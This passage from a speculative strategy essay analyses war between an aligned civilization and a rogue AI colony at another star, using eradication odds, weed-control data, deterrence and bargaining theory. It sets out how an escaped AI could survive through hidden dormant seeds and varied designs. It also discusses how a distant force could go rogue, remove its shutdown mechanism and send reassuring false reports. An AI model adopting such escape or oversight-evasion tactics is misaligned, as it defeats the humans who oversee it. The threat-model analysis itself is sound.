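Comets may be too few to hide behind. The economist Robin Hanson considered a future in which predators hunt prey throughout a solar system, and thought the predators could map and track even a hundred billion comets. Jordan Stone quotes the passage in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

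Whoever controls the star could easily supply the material for such a search. Sending a one-tonne inspection craft to each comet would take 100 billion tonnes of craft in total, a millionth of the mass of the thinnest full swarm. Travel time is a bigger problem, because at the speed of the fleeing seeds the craft would need a century to reach 10,000 AU and a thousand years to reach the outer edge of the cloud, around 100,000 AU out. The search would also be harder if the star had more comets, and common estimates for the Sun put the number wider than a kilometer in the trillions.

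A seed could also drift alone instead of hiding in a comet. A 1,000-tonne machine is only about ten meters across and could look like a small rock. If 10,000 of them drifted within 10,000 AU of the star, neighbors would be about 750 AU apart, or 25 times Neptune's distance from the Sun.

In a comment on Stone's essay, Aviel Parrack says a civilization could fly off with a few kilograms of material and build many powered refuges of this kind between the stars. He argues that even a swarm of ruthless replicators would not bother to search interstellar space for them for millennia. He once found this reassuring, but later realized that it protects terrible civilizations as well as good ones. A determined searcher can detect the heat from a refuge that runs on fusion, which weakens his example. The argument is much stronger for dormant machines, and stronger still if they are between stars, where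 the volume to search is far larger.

The colony uses ten million tonnes of material for its seeds and the aligned side uses 100 billion tonnes for inspection craft, so k for eradication is roughly 10,000. Smaller craft would lower the figure and drifting seeds would raise it. A civilization that controlled the star could supply that much material, but a newly landed force could not.

### One survivor is enough

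If each seed has the same independent chance p of being found, the chance of finding all N of them is

P = p^N

If there are 10,000 seeds and the search has a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one, P, the chance of finding them all, is about 1 in 22,000, and on average ten seeds survive. The table shows how the result changes with the number of seeds and the quality of the search.

| Hidden seeds | 99% chance of finding each | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
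|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 1 in 22,000 | 37% | 99% |

The aligned side's best protection is to arrive while the colony has few seeds. After 30 years, a colony that doubles every five years has about 64,000 tonnes. If it puts a tenth of that into seeds, it has six of them, and a search with a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one has a better than 99 percent chance of finding them all.

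Repeated searches help if the misses are independent. If each sweep has a 90 percent chance of finding each remaining seed, six sweeps would have about a 99 percent chance of clearing a system that started with 10,000 seeds. But a seed that escapes one sweep because the sensors can't detect it will probably escape the next one too. If one seed in a hundred is hidden that well, 100 will remain however often the aligned side searches. The aligned side also doesn't know how many seeds there were, so it can't tell when it has found them all.

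Shared features can also work against the colony. Toby Ord, commenting on Stone's essay, notes that settlements in different places are good backups against separate accidents but don't help against a danger that reaches them all at once. Similarly, if hidden seeds share a design, the aligned side could learn from a captured one what to look for, or which signal wakes the rest. A careful colony would vary its designs and hiding places and erase the list of locations. But it could then no longer direct the seeds, which would have to rely on timers or on what they could observe.

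A survivor matters only if it can regrow undisturbed. Suppose the aligned side destroys the visible colony and leaves, and then one 1,000-tonne seed reactivates in the inner system and starts doubling its mass every year. A force that left the Sun when this regrowth was seen there would arrive 21 years after the seed reactivated and face a new colony of about two billion tonnes.

So eradication needs a garrison that stays. If its telescopes sweep the sky every two weeks, the garrison learns about a working factory 10,000 AU away 58 days after the factory starts. A projectile at half light speed then takes 116 days to reach it. The total is less than six months, so a factory that doubles yearly doesn't have time to double even once. The garrison only has to be there whenever a dormant seed wakes, so it doesn't have to find the seeds first. It has to stay for as long as the seeds might still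 work, and nobody knows how long that is.

### Hunters that starve

The aligned side might prefer to send self-replicating hunters that track down the colony's machines and build copies of themselves from the wreckage. Studies of whether alien probes might have preyed on one another, and so left the sky looking empty, bear on this plan. They borrow the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. In their simplest form, with x prey and y predators,

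dx/dt = ax − bxy and dy/dt = cxy − ey

Here a is the prey's growth rate, b and c describe the effects of encounters between predators and prey, and e is the rate at which predators die without food. The populations can balance when the number of prey, x, equals e/c, which is never zero. When prey become scarce, the predators starve before they catch the last ones. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, applied such models to probes moving through a network of stars and found many stable outcomes with large numbers of prey, which sometimes outnumbered the predators. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) criticizes some of his assumptions and how he set up the equations, but also concludes that predators would not explain why we see no alien probes.

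However, hunters could build themselves from ordinary rock and sunlight instead of living on their prey. Then *y* stays constant, and the colony's machines decline whenever *by* is larger than *a*. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) argues for a related condition, that predation noticeably slows the prey's growth only when its rate comes close to their rate of reproduction. Dormant seeds don't reproduce, so *a* is zero, but *b* is also zero if the hunters can't find them.

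### What weeds can tell

People have long experience of removing things that spread by copying themselves, such as weeds. *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* adopts a definition of eradication as the removal of every individual of a species from an area it is unlikely to recolonize. Panetta and Timmins, in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions*, say the basic condition is removing weeds faster than they increase "at all population densities". This condition is hardest to meet near the end, when few plants remain and each takes longer to find.

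The most useful numbers come from a paper by Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn in *Turning the Tide*, a conference volume edited by Veitch and Clout (2002). They examined 53 infestations of 18 weed species that the State of California had tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. The state counted an infestation as eradicated when nobody found the weed there for three years in a row.

| Area of the infestation | Eradicated | Still under treatment | Average work hours, eradicated | Average work hours so far, still under treatment |
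|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectare | 13 | 2 | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1 to 1 hectare | 3 | 4 | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1 to 100 hectares | 5 | 9 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101 to 1,000 hectares | 3 | 10 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 0 | 4 | none | 42,751 |

Effort doesn't explain the successes, because in every size class the unfinished projects had already used more hours on average than the finished ones. Rejmánek and Pitcairn conclude that professionals can usually eradicate a patch smaller than a hectare, but are very unlikely to eradicate an infestation over 1,000 hectares with realistic resources. In the three successes above 100 hectares, crews had to search the whole area, but the plants needing treatment covered less than one hectare in each case. A few seeds in a comet cloud would be a similar problem, with little to destroy and a great deal to search.

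The volume's example of successful containment is the parasitic weed *Striga asiatica* in North and South Carolina. Over 45 years, a program costing more than 250 million dollars reduced the infested area by 99.86 percent, from 20,000 square kilometers to 28 square kilometers of very light growth, but did not eradicate the weed.

Veitch and Clout write that eradication is easiest with small, isolated populations that breed slowly and have no dormant stage. A rogue colony is isolated, but it breeds fast and can lie dormant. They also report that New Zealanders can now clear Norway rats from islands over a thousand times larger than those they cleared 40 years earlier. An aligned side that held the star might also improve its searches over time.

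Weeds don't choose where to hide, wait for the crews to leave or shoot at them, as a rogue AI could. Their seeds die after some years, while a machine's lifetime depends on its design. Garrisons can also find their targets more easily than weed crews can, because a growing factory glows in the infrared, while a young thistle looks like the grass around it. Even for weeds the evidence is limited. Pluess, Cannon and colleagues note in *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (2012) that advice about what makes eradication succeed had come mainly from individual cases. The California figures support the claim that a delay makes eradication much harder, but they don't give a success rate for a star system.

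### Distance and destructive power

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the Mercury plan, thinks the balance between attack and defense depends on how far apart the two sides are. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, he says that someone on Mars is hard to hit because a missile takes months to arrive, so spreading out favors the defender. In Earth orbit, lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous because everything is close together. He suspects that war gets harder as people first move outward, then easier once they can travel between stars and reach every solar system, and that on the scale of a galaxy it may again take too long. He calls the question very unclear and says that it partly depends on physics.

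The rogue colony is at the middle distance, where Sandberg is least reassuring. A target that moves at random, like Millidge's shifting habitats, doesn't need to see an attack coming. This answers a reader of the interview who objected that defenders can't dodge light-speed weapons because nobody sees them before they hit. To survive bad luck, Sandberg advises keeping backup civilizations that can resettle what the others lose, and this would work just as well for a rogue AI.

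Stone argued the opposite in his 2025 essay. He wrote that war has usually favored the defense, but that the power to destroy has always been greater than the power to build or protect. For example, countries take thousands of years to create, and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. He expected destruction to overcome every defense at the limits of technology. Star systems might be easy to defend for a while, perhaps until a civilization can use all the energy of a star, but after that the offense would dominate. He said he was very uncertain and that most people he had talked to disagreed.

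His nuclear example fits crippling better than eradication. Missiles can destroy cities because everyone knows where the cities are, and they would not find every person who had gone into hiding. His stronger examples are threats that spread by themselves and so might reach what no one can find. These are his guesses for four of them:

| Threat | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilization once started |
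|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |

Vacuum decay would happen if empty space could fall into a more stable state. The change would spread from its starting point at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. It would eradicate a rogue colony, including any dormant seeds, but if the colony were ten light-years away, the decay would reach the Solar System ten years later. Only an attacker indifferent to its own survival would use it. Lukas Finnveden, a critic in the comments, adds that the 50 percent estimate refers to whether decay is possible at all, and that the survey behind it gave a much lower chance that anyone could trigger it. Stone replied that arbitrarily advanced technology can bring about anything physics permits. Finnveden answered that physicists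 can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms.

Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. It could consume the colony's planets without reaching a seed hundreds of AU from the nearest contaminated body. A form that scattered fragments widely enough to hit every seed would probably send some fragments to other stars as well. But Stone thinks a very advanced civilization could probably overcome this danger, perhaps by repelling the material with gravitational waves.

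Self-replicating hunters are the only one of these weapons that could spare their makers, since they can carry instructions about what to attack. But according to the 2022 study of predator probes, a large copying error could produce machines that no longer recognize their own kind and treat them as raw material. Even without such errors, hunters would have to fight the colony like any other landing force. Finnveden expects a technically advanced civilization to notice and destroy such machines before they become dangerous. He puts the chance that war in space favors the attacker at less than half.

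Stone has since moved toward that view. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026) he writes that basic physics probably settles the question in favor of the defense, although the size of its advantage is hard to determine. He puts the probability that galaxy-wide threats exist and could destroy a galactic civilization at 20 to 70 percent, "depending on the day". He suggests that star systems could surround themselves with debris to destroy anything arriving near light speed, much as a colony might use dust screens against rods. He now considers self-replicating spacecraft potentially easy to defend against, unless someone releases them into uninhabited space and lets them grow. A rogue colony at an empty star would fall under that exception. His revised view suggests that the aligned side should arrive early, because hunters that arrive late would probably achieve little.

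## Command, trust and bargaining when messages take years

An aligned side that wants to arrive early has to launch before it knows much about the colony, and it soon loses the ability to change its plans. In the standard case, sending a message to the target star and getting a reply takes 20 years.

### One campaign, year by year

Suppose the aligned side launches as soon as it sees the landing. The ships that have to stop at the star travel at half light speed, because fusion rockets can't practically brake from 0.9 of light speed. Projectiles travelling at that higher speed leave later, so that they arrive with the ships. Years count from the rogue probe's departure, and the times exclude braking, which would add months or years.

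| Year | What happens | What home can see of the colony |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The rogue probe lands | Nothing yet |
| 30 | Home sees the landing and launches the ships | The landing |
| 39 | Home launches the projectiles | A colony 9 years old |
| 40 | Light from the ships' launch reaches the colony | A colony 10 years old |
| 50 | Projectiles and ships arrive | A colony 20 years old |
| 60 | News of the battle reaches home | The battle |
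| 70 | The first orders or beams that take account of the news arrive | The tenth year after the battle |
| 80 | Ships sent in response arrive | The twentieth year after the battle |

Any order from home must be sent by year 40 to reach the star before the fighting begins. If the colony doubles in mass every year, the newest picture available by then will show a colony of about a million tonnes, but the force will face one of about a trillion tonnes.

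Ships that need advice from home before they arrive have to ask for it early, because the question must travel back and the answer must then catch up with ships that are still flying away. At a fraction v of light speed, a question sent t years into the flight gets its answer t(1 + v)/(1 − v) years into the flight. At half light speed that is 3t, so on a 20-year trip the last useful question leaves the ships 6.7 years in. A projectile covering the same 10 light-years at 0.9 of light speed has to send its question within the first seven months.

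Commanders at home also have few useful orders to give. The ships carry only enough fuel to stop once, so they can't turn back. They could fly past the star without braking, or brake early and drift between the stars. A projectile can steer slightly aside and miss, which is the closest thing to a recall.

The ships see much more of the colony's history during their flight than home does. At launch they see the colony's landing, and by arrival they see its present state, so they watch 30 years of its history in a 20-year flight. In year 40 they see the colony at age 15, while home sees it at age 10. The force should therefore decide whether and how to attack, whoever formally holds the authority.

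### What the aligned side can arrange in advance

Strikes from several stars can still arrive together, because the forces at each star need only a calendar and their distance to the target to time their launch. Suppose the aligned side also holds star B, eight light-years from the Sun and six from the colony, and star C, 12 from the Sun and 15 from the colony. All three launch projectiles at 0.9 of light speed. The table compares waiting for an order from the Sun with a standing plan, under which the forces at each star launch when they see the landing themselves, or later if needed for the strikes to arrive together.

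| Who strikes | Years from landing to impact, ordered from the Sun | Years from landing to impact, standing plan |
|---|---|---|
| Star B alone | 24.7 | 12.7 |
| The Sun alone | 21.1 | 21.1 |
| The Sun and star B together | 24.7 | 21.1 |
| All three together | 38.7 | 31.7 |

Letting star B act alone helps far more than combining all three, because a colony that doubles yearly is about 350 times smaller after 12.7 years than after 21.1. But star B's leaders would then be starting a war on their own judgment, and nobody else could stop them.

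Reinforcements sent on request arrive too late. If the colony is 10 light-years away and ships travel at half the speed of light, a call for help sent in year 50 brings ships in year 80. Home can instead send a wave every year without being asked, but by the time it learns how the first battle went, it has launched 30 more waves, and 20 of those are still in flight. If the first wave won, the waves in flight can serve as a garrison, but if it lost, they arrive one at a time at a colony that knows they are coming.

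An article in The Space Review recalls that in the old empires a command could arrive after the facts had changed. Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, points out that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia in the 19th century. A ten-year delay would be 40 times longer. *Xenology*, an introduction to the study of extraterrestrial civilizations, proposes that an interstellar government could keep outposts and supply depots near its populated centers and dispatch warships from them by remote control. An outpost near the target would shorten the aligned side's delay but would have to make most of its own decisions.

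Within the colony's system, messages between the inner planets take minutes, and a round trip to 100 AU takes about 28 hours. A round trip between home and the colony takes some 6,000 times longer. The colony's shorter delays give it an advantage over home, but not over a force that has already landed, which has the same delays.

If a rogue AI spreads to several stars, its branches also can't consult one another in time, and it has to trust copies of itself that it can't supervise. In *MAD with aliens?*, a paper on whether nuclear deterrence would work between civilizations, Korhonen (2013) expects colonies around different stars to make their own decisions about war with their neighbors. He was thinking of living colonists, and copies of one AI might diverge less, but they would still act on different information.

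### Trusting a force that can take a star

Since the aligned side can't supervise its landing force from home, it has to send AI that can conquer a star system without asking permission. If that AI's aims change, the aligned side will have created a second rogue AI.

Millidge's essay on war between galaxies sets aside the risk that a distant force's goals will drift from those of the civilization that sent it. He assumes a fairly unified, "self-aligned" AI civilization whose error correction leaves little room for its parts to diverge. Error correction works well against random damage, because a ship can carry many copies of its software, compare them and repair the faulty ones. It is less effective against changes that come from learning. The force has to adapt for 20 years in flight and perhaps centuries afterward, and a checksum can't show whether learning has changed its goals. The colony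 may also try to corrupt the force with false messages or hostile code. Millidge leaves cyber and propaganda warfare out of his analysis too, though he expects mature AI civilizations to defend well against hacking.

A remote off-switch helps little, because an order takes ten years to arrive and an enemy who learned the code could use it first. Home could instead build the force to shut down unless its permission keeps being renewed. Home would notice bad behavior after ten years and stop sending renewals, but the last one would arrive ten years after that. A corrupted force would therefore have at least 20 years to remove the shutdown mechanism.

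The damage depends on where the force goes wrong. If it goes rogue after defeating the colony, one rogue has replaced another at a star that was already lost, but the new one has weapons designed for taking star systems, knows home's defenses, and may keep sending reassuring reports. Sending more forces raises the risk. If each has an independent one percent chance of going rogue, the chance of at least one new rogue is about 10 percent with ten forces and 63 percent with 100.

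### A guard on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a way to control distant settlements without commanding them from home. Every probe leaving the Solar System would carry a "nightwatchman", an artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that enforces a short list of rules. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", whose only role is to protect people and property.

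The space governance supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario about how humanity should handle superintelligence, mentions nightwatchmen in passing as a way to stop colonies from seizing stars that belong to others. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum credits the scenario to Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Forethought notes that Aviel Parrack had already described something similar in a comment on the same forum, and that others in the effective altruism movement had been thinking along these lines for a while.

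In Forethought's version, the nightwatchman keeps a decisive military advantage inside its colony. It watches heavy industry and any new superintelligence, and every probe that leaves must carry a copy of the nightwatchman. It would stop anyone from seizing others' property, creating astronomical amounts of suffering or doing anything that could destroy the universe. It could also enforce contracts between stars and accept new rules from legitimate authorities elsewhere. The argument for a guard at every star is that punishment from far away comes too late, so violations must be prevented locally.

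Forethought accepts several objections to its proposal. The rules might be bad and hard to change, and rogue actors could find a way around a code that is too loose. The surveillance would be extensive, which for some people makes the future worth less in itself. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal unless developers can give strong guarantees that the guard will enforce only the narrow code. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* raises a related objection to the *AI 2040* supplement, arguing that it would turn the wealth distribution from before advanced AI into permanent property rights over cosmic resources. A guard that enforced those rights would make the dispute harder to reopen.

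They also accept that identical guards could all share one fatal bug. Using different designs avoids that, but each added design makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has a 0.1 percent chance of a fatal flaw and there are 1,000 settled stars. A single shared design has a 0.1 percent chance of leaving all 1,000 stars unprotected, while a separate, independent design for each star gives a 63 percent chance that at least one star is unprotected. The expected number of stars left unprotected is one in both cases. Varied designs are safer if stars are easy to defend, because a single failure stays local, but a single well-tested design looks better if one rogue star can ruin the rest.

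A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests instead increasing people's resources tenfold at a time inside the Solar System, to see what goes wrong before distances become large.

In a footnote, Forethought warns against sending probes first and guards afterward, because a rogue star system might "outrun or overpower a nightwatchman sent too late". In the standard case, the aligned side's force is such a late guard. A nightwatchman could have stopped a probe that was launched in good faith but changed its aims during the voyage, but an AI that escaped from the Solar System would never have taken one along. The proposal could still help with the landing force, which might carry a guard to check it, though the aligned side would then have to trust the guard.

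### Does war pay?

Millidge thinks an attacker in a war between mature galaxies would lose more resources than it could gain by settling what was left. Even a paperclip-maximizing AI would end up with fewer paperclips if it invaded its neighbor, so he expects it to stay home once the colonization phase is over. He allows that an attacker might still invade if it hated the defender for ideological or other reasons unrelated to profit, or if it could catch a young, inexperienced civilization with a first strike that took few resources.

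His accounting doesn't directly apply to a single star, because he pictures wars lasting millions or billions of years. If the aligned side used the Sun's entire output for a century, it would use one fifty-millionth of the energy a similar star gives off over five billion years. Even a small chance of capturing the star intact would justify using that much energy.

The better economic argument against the war is that settling an empty star takes far fewer resources than capturing an occupied one. With a perfect launcher, one day of the Sun's output could send out about 3.5 million 1,000-tonne seeds at half light speed, along with the fusion fuel they need for braking. That is about 35 seeds for every star within 200 light-years. While unclaimed stars remain, nobody who only wants energy should fight for an occupied one.

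The aligned side has reasons to fight that these calculations leave out. Forethought lists harms that one rogue star could impose on everyone else even if no star can conquer another, including a wasteful race for resources and astronomical suffering. Millidge would class a war to prevent suffering as one of his "irrational" exceptions, but such a war is irrational only if energy is all that counts. The aligned side also faces his other exception, a young colony.

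### Surprise attack and retaliation

*Colder Wars*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that space makes surprise attacks almost inevitable. Four features made a nuclear first strike tempting early in the Cold War: attacks can come from many places at once, each one is devastating, nothing can stop them, and the victim sees them too late to respond. Gwern thinks all four hold more strongly in space. An attacker could secretly enter the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, and push objects toward the inner planets, or send a guided asteroid from another star.

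A counter-argument in the essay weakens this. Gwern accepts that a network of telescopes and one very large laser on a planet would beat any plausible fleet. He replies that an asteroid could carry lasers and armor too, and would only have to survive until impact. He says it is unclear which side has the advantage, then assumes the attacker does. He also argues that shattering a fast-moving body is useless because the same mass keeps coming. That is true if it shatters shortly before impact, but if a ten-tonne rod breaks up a light-day away, almost all the debris misses.

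The usual way to deter a first strike is to ensure that enough weapons survive it to retaliate. Gwern imagines a fleet that waits silently in deep space, listens for a regular signal from home, and attacks if the signal stops. He doubts that this would keep the peace, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Nuclear fallout can be traced to the country that made the bomb, but an attack with a comet from the victim's own system leaves no such evidence, and an attacker could also steal a comet from a third party. This objection mostly disappears in the standard case, where there are two sides and each knows where the other lives. It would return if there were several rogue colonies or several human factions.

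Korhonen reaches the opposite conclusion from the same Cold War history. American planners seriously proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build enough hydrogen bombs, and the proposal lost partly because some warheads would always have got through. An attacker has to be nearly certain of destroying every means of retaliation, while the defender only has to be able to cause unacceptable damage. He puts the chance of punishment at

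P = 1 − (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)

where the four terms are the chances that the attacker has identified the right targets, hits them hard enough, destroys the ability to retaliate for good, and has no other civilization nearby that will strike it in response. At 95 percent confidence in each, the chance of punishment is 18.5 percent, and at 90 percent it is 34 percent. He judges from debates about nuclear strategy that a threat to destroy between one and ten percent of a civilization may be enough to deter it.

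If no third civilization is involved, 95 percent confidence in each of the other three steps still leaves a 14 percent chance of retaliation. The aligned side couldn't honestly claim 95 percent against a colony with thousands of hidden seeds. But those seeds would need years to become a threat, and a garrison might find them first. Korhonen stresses how quickly survivors recover, using the example of 5,000 people who grow to seven billion in about 700 years at one percent a year. That growth would actually take about 1,400 years at one percent, or 700 at two percent. Machines that doubled every year would manage the same increase in just over 20 years.

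A colony that doubles its power every year gains the ability to retaliate against the Earth somewhere between the ages of 10 and 21. A ten-year-old colony would have to collect energy for about 45 years at its current rate to accelerate one ten-tonne rod to 0.9 of light speed, while a 21-year-old colony collects that much every eight days. Such a rod carries more than 40 times the energy of the world's nuclear weapons, which Korhonen estimates at 6.5 billion tonnes of TNT. A colony that sees the landing force leave in year 40, when it is 20 years old, has ten years to fire back before the ships arrive. Whether its rods got through would depend on the Solar System's mirrors and dust screens.

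Threats against the colony work less well. An AI with copies hidden around its star has no population it must protect, and destroying its swarm would set it back but not eliminate it. If the aligned side wanted to capture the star, the colony could also threaten to destroy everything of value there. In *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, a talk on very large-scale conflict, Sandberg lists such scorched-earth strategies among the things that would stop wars in space, along with an advantage for defenders and borders between civilizations of nearly equal technology. He thinks mutually assured destruction fails at large enough scales, though ten light-years may not be large enough.

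Two bright swarms that could each be crippled by a first strike might also fight from fear alone. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side may strike because it expects the other to. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) cites a 1989 argument by the political scientist Robert Powell that no such spiral of fear arises between rational opponents. Whether or not Powell is right, moving essential industry off predictable orbits reduces the temptation to strike first.

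### Why a bargain could fail

Fearon asks why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things both sides value and they would always have been better off agreeing to the same outcome without it. Suppose the aligned side has a 60 percent chance of winning the star, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the star's value in the war. Fighting is then worth 50 percent of the star to the aligned side and 30 percent to the colony, so both would prefer any division that gives the aligned side between 50 and 70 percent. For example, the colony could keep its star and promise never to send probes.

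In "Rationalist Explanations for War," James Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rivals fail to reach deals that both would prefer to fighting. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and can gain by bluffing about them. This problem would be severe with a rogue colony. If the colony had a hidden fleet, it couldn't prove it without showing the enemy where to aim, and if it had none, it would have good reason to pretend it did. The aligned side would be judging these claims from observations ten years old.

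The other reason is that nobody can force the parties to keep their word. A rising power would make concessions while it is weak, but it can't bind itself to honor them once it is strong, so its rival may prefer to fight now. A self-replicating colony is an extreme case of a rising power. If the aligned side's chance of winning falls from 60 percent to one percent over ten years, the colony will by then reject any deal that gives the aligned side more than about 11 percent of what is at stake, and the aligned side can foresee this. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's theory to countries racing to build AI and also identifies commitment problems as the larger danger.

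Fearon mentions a third possibility, that some prizes can't be divided, but finds it less convincing because states can trade other things or take turns. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. Starlight can be divided, but the difficulty would be getting both sides to respect the division for a billion years.

The incentive to fight a preventive war is strongest in the colony's first two or three decades, when the aligned side has barely had time to react. It eases when the colony stops growing. Once both sides use nearly all the light of their stars, their relative strength stops shifting, so a bargain that is fair when made would still look fair a century later.

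If home sends terms on the day its ships leave, in year 30, the terms reach the colony in year 40. The colony's reply reaches home in year 50, as the ships arrive, but home's last chance to send an order that could stop them was in year 40. The ships would receive the reply on the way, in year 43, so the AI commanding them would have to judge whether it was sincere, and might have to accept a surrender that home had never considered.

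### Could anyone verify or enforce a deal?

From ten light-years away, telescopes could follow the growth of a Dyson swarm and measure the colony's total heat, but they could not see most of what a treaty would need to cover. A saturated colony could launch a 20-kilogram probe of the kind Armstrong and Sandberg describe at half light speed with less than a billionth of a second of its output, so a promise not to settle other stars would be very hard to check from home.

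A colony's use of its computers is just as hard to check. In an example from Forethought, Earl on Earth promises to run hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy promises to run copies of Earl in return. From a distance, both kinds of computing probably look the same. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out.

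If the two sides occupy neighboring stars ten light-years apart, the aligned side would see a visible violation after ten years, and a beam sent in reply would land ten years later. A colony that doubles yearly could gain a decisive advantage from 20 years of cheating, so a limit on the size of a young colony would be useless. For two saturated civilizations with billions of years ahead of them, 20 years is negligible, and each could answer a broken promise by withdrawing its own. They could trade designs or scientific results in small installments, about five exchanges a century, and lose little if the other side stopped. Treaties about expansion would still be fragile, because a probe that reaches an empty star 20 years before its rival may keep that star permanently.

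Inspectors would make a deal easier to check, but they would have to live inside the colony. A cryptographic signature could prove that a report came from the inspector, but not that the colony hadn't deceived or taken over the inspector first. An inspector strong enough to resist would need something like the nightwatchman's decisive advantage, and the colony would be surrendering if it accepted one.

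Korhonen calls it nearly impossible to make meaningful agreements to end an interstellar conflict and monitor them over the long term. But a truce would need little monitoring if each side kept only the stars it could defend anyway. Neither would gain much by attacking, so they could hold to it without trusting each other. The truce would leave the rogue AI alive and in possession of a star, so it would attract the aligned side only if that side could tolerate what the colony does there.

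Courts offer a better way to bind the two sides while the AI is still within their reach. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that humans and AIs with different goals are by default in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other although both would prefer peace. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue, so that each side has something to lose from conflict and a way to enforce promises. Those rights depend on a legal system that can act against whoever breaks a contract. If an AI might flee to another star, humans could offer it these terms before it leaves, while each side can still check within days whether the other is keeping them.

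## Whether a spreading rogue expansion can be encircled

If the aligned side can neither remove the colony nor trust a deal with it, it can still try to keep the rogue AI from taking other stars. It could blockade the colony's star or settle the surrounding stars before the rogue AI reaches them.

### Quarantining one star

Guards around the star would have to detect every probe that leaves and hit it in flight. Telescopes near the Sun would not help, because they could hardly detect a single launch and would see it ten years late.

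The guards therefore have to be inside the system, so a landing force must already have won a foothold there. Suppose the force sets up the same defense that the colony might use against landers, with 400 laser stations 100 AU from the star, each able to hit anything within 10 AU. Light from a launch reaches the stations in 14 hours, and a probe traveling at half light speed arrives after 28, so the stations have 14 hours to aim. A probe that flies straight past a station stays within its range for about five and a half hours. Destroying the probe takes little energy, because hitting a one-milligram grain at that speed releases as much energy as three tonnes of TNT.

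As with hidden seeds, one missed probe may be enough for the rogue expansion to continue. If the rogue AI sends 100,000 probes and the guards stop each one with a probability of 99.99 percent, ten escape on average, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping them all, the guards would have to stop each one with a probability of 99.99999 percent.

A colony can easily send 100,000 probes. Twenty-one years after landing, the two-billion-tonne colony could use a 50 percent efficient launcher to send one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 20-kilogram fusion probes every six minutes, reaching 100,000 in a little over a year. A saturated colony would need less than a thousandth of a second of its output to launch them all. Four rings of stations that each stop 99 percent of the probes reaching them would have a 99.9 percent chance of stopping all 100,000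 only if a probe that gets past one ring is no more likely than any other to get past the next. But a probe too cold and dark for one ring's sensors to detect would probably get past the others too.

Robin Hanson describes a similar weakness in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*. He expects a future world government to be tempted to ban interstellar settlement, because independent colonies could undo its rules on matters such as population and economic competition. But a single sustained failure to enforce the ban could cancel every earlier success, and he thinks the problem gets worse with more colonies, longer distances and better technology. One reader commented that thousands of people a year escape from North Korea despite its strict limits on emigration, and asked what it would take to bring that number to zero forever. A rogue colony could be harder to contain than a government's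 own people, few of whom own a launcher, because it could put a whole star's output into escaping.

If the guards see a probe escape, they can send a projectile to stop it before it founds a colony. At 0.9 of light speed, a projectile that leaves within 8.9 years of the probe's launch reaches a star ten light-years away before the probe does, and the probe has to brake there in plain view. The only defense against probes that nobody notices is to have guards at the stars where they might land, so a serious quarantine of one star turns into a program to settle its neighbors. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a report on how fast a civilization could settle the universe, uses a density of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year. That makes about 17 stars within 10 light-years of the colony, 134 within 20 and 2,100 within 50.

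### How fast an expansion spreads

An expansion that advances from star to star spends part of its time flying and part of it building the next ships. If each hop covers h light-years, the ships travel at a fraction v of light speed and each stop lasts b years, the front speed is

u = h / (h/v + b)

The table gives front speeds, as fractions of light speed, for hops of ten light-years.

| Years at each stop | Ships at 0.5 of light speed | Ships at 0.9 |
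|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 250 | 0.037 | 0.038 |

A colony that doubles every year needs a stop of about 50 years to complete a Dyson swarm. With stops that long, faster ships make little difference. Halving the stop would raise the slower expansion's front speed from 0.14 to 0.22 of light speed, while ships travelling at light speed would raise it only to 0.17.

Longer hops make ship speed matter more. With hops of 50 light-years and the same 50-year stops, the front speeds are 0.33 and 0.47 of light speed. Launching a probe takes about the same energy however far it flies, so a colony with enough energy doesn't need to hop. A saturated colony could launch a fission probe to every star within 200 light-years in under a second, and its front would then move at the speed of its ships. Wear limits this strategy. Sandberg notes that once a probe is likely to hit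 a grain it can't survive, the number of probes needed to get one through grows exponentially with distance.

### Overtaking from the same starting point

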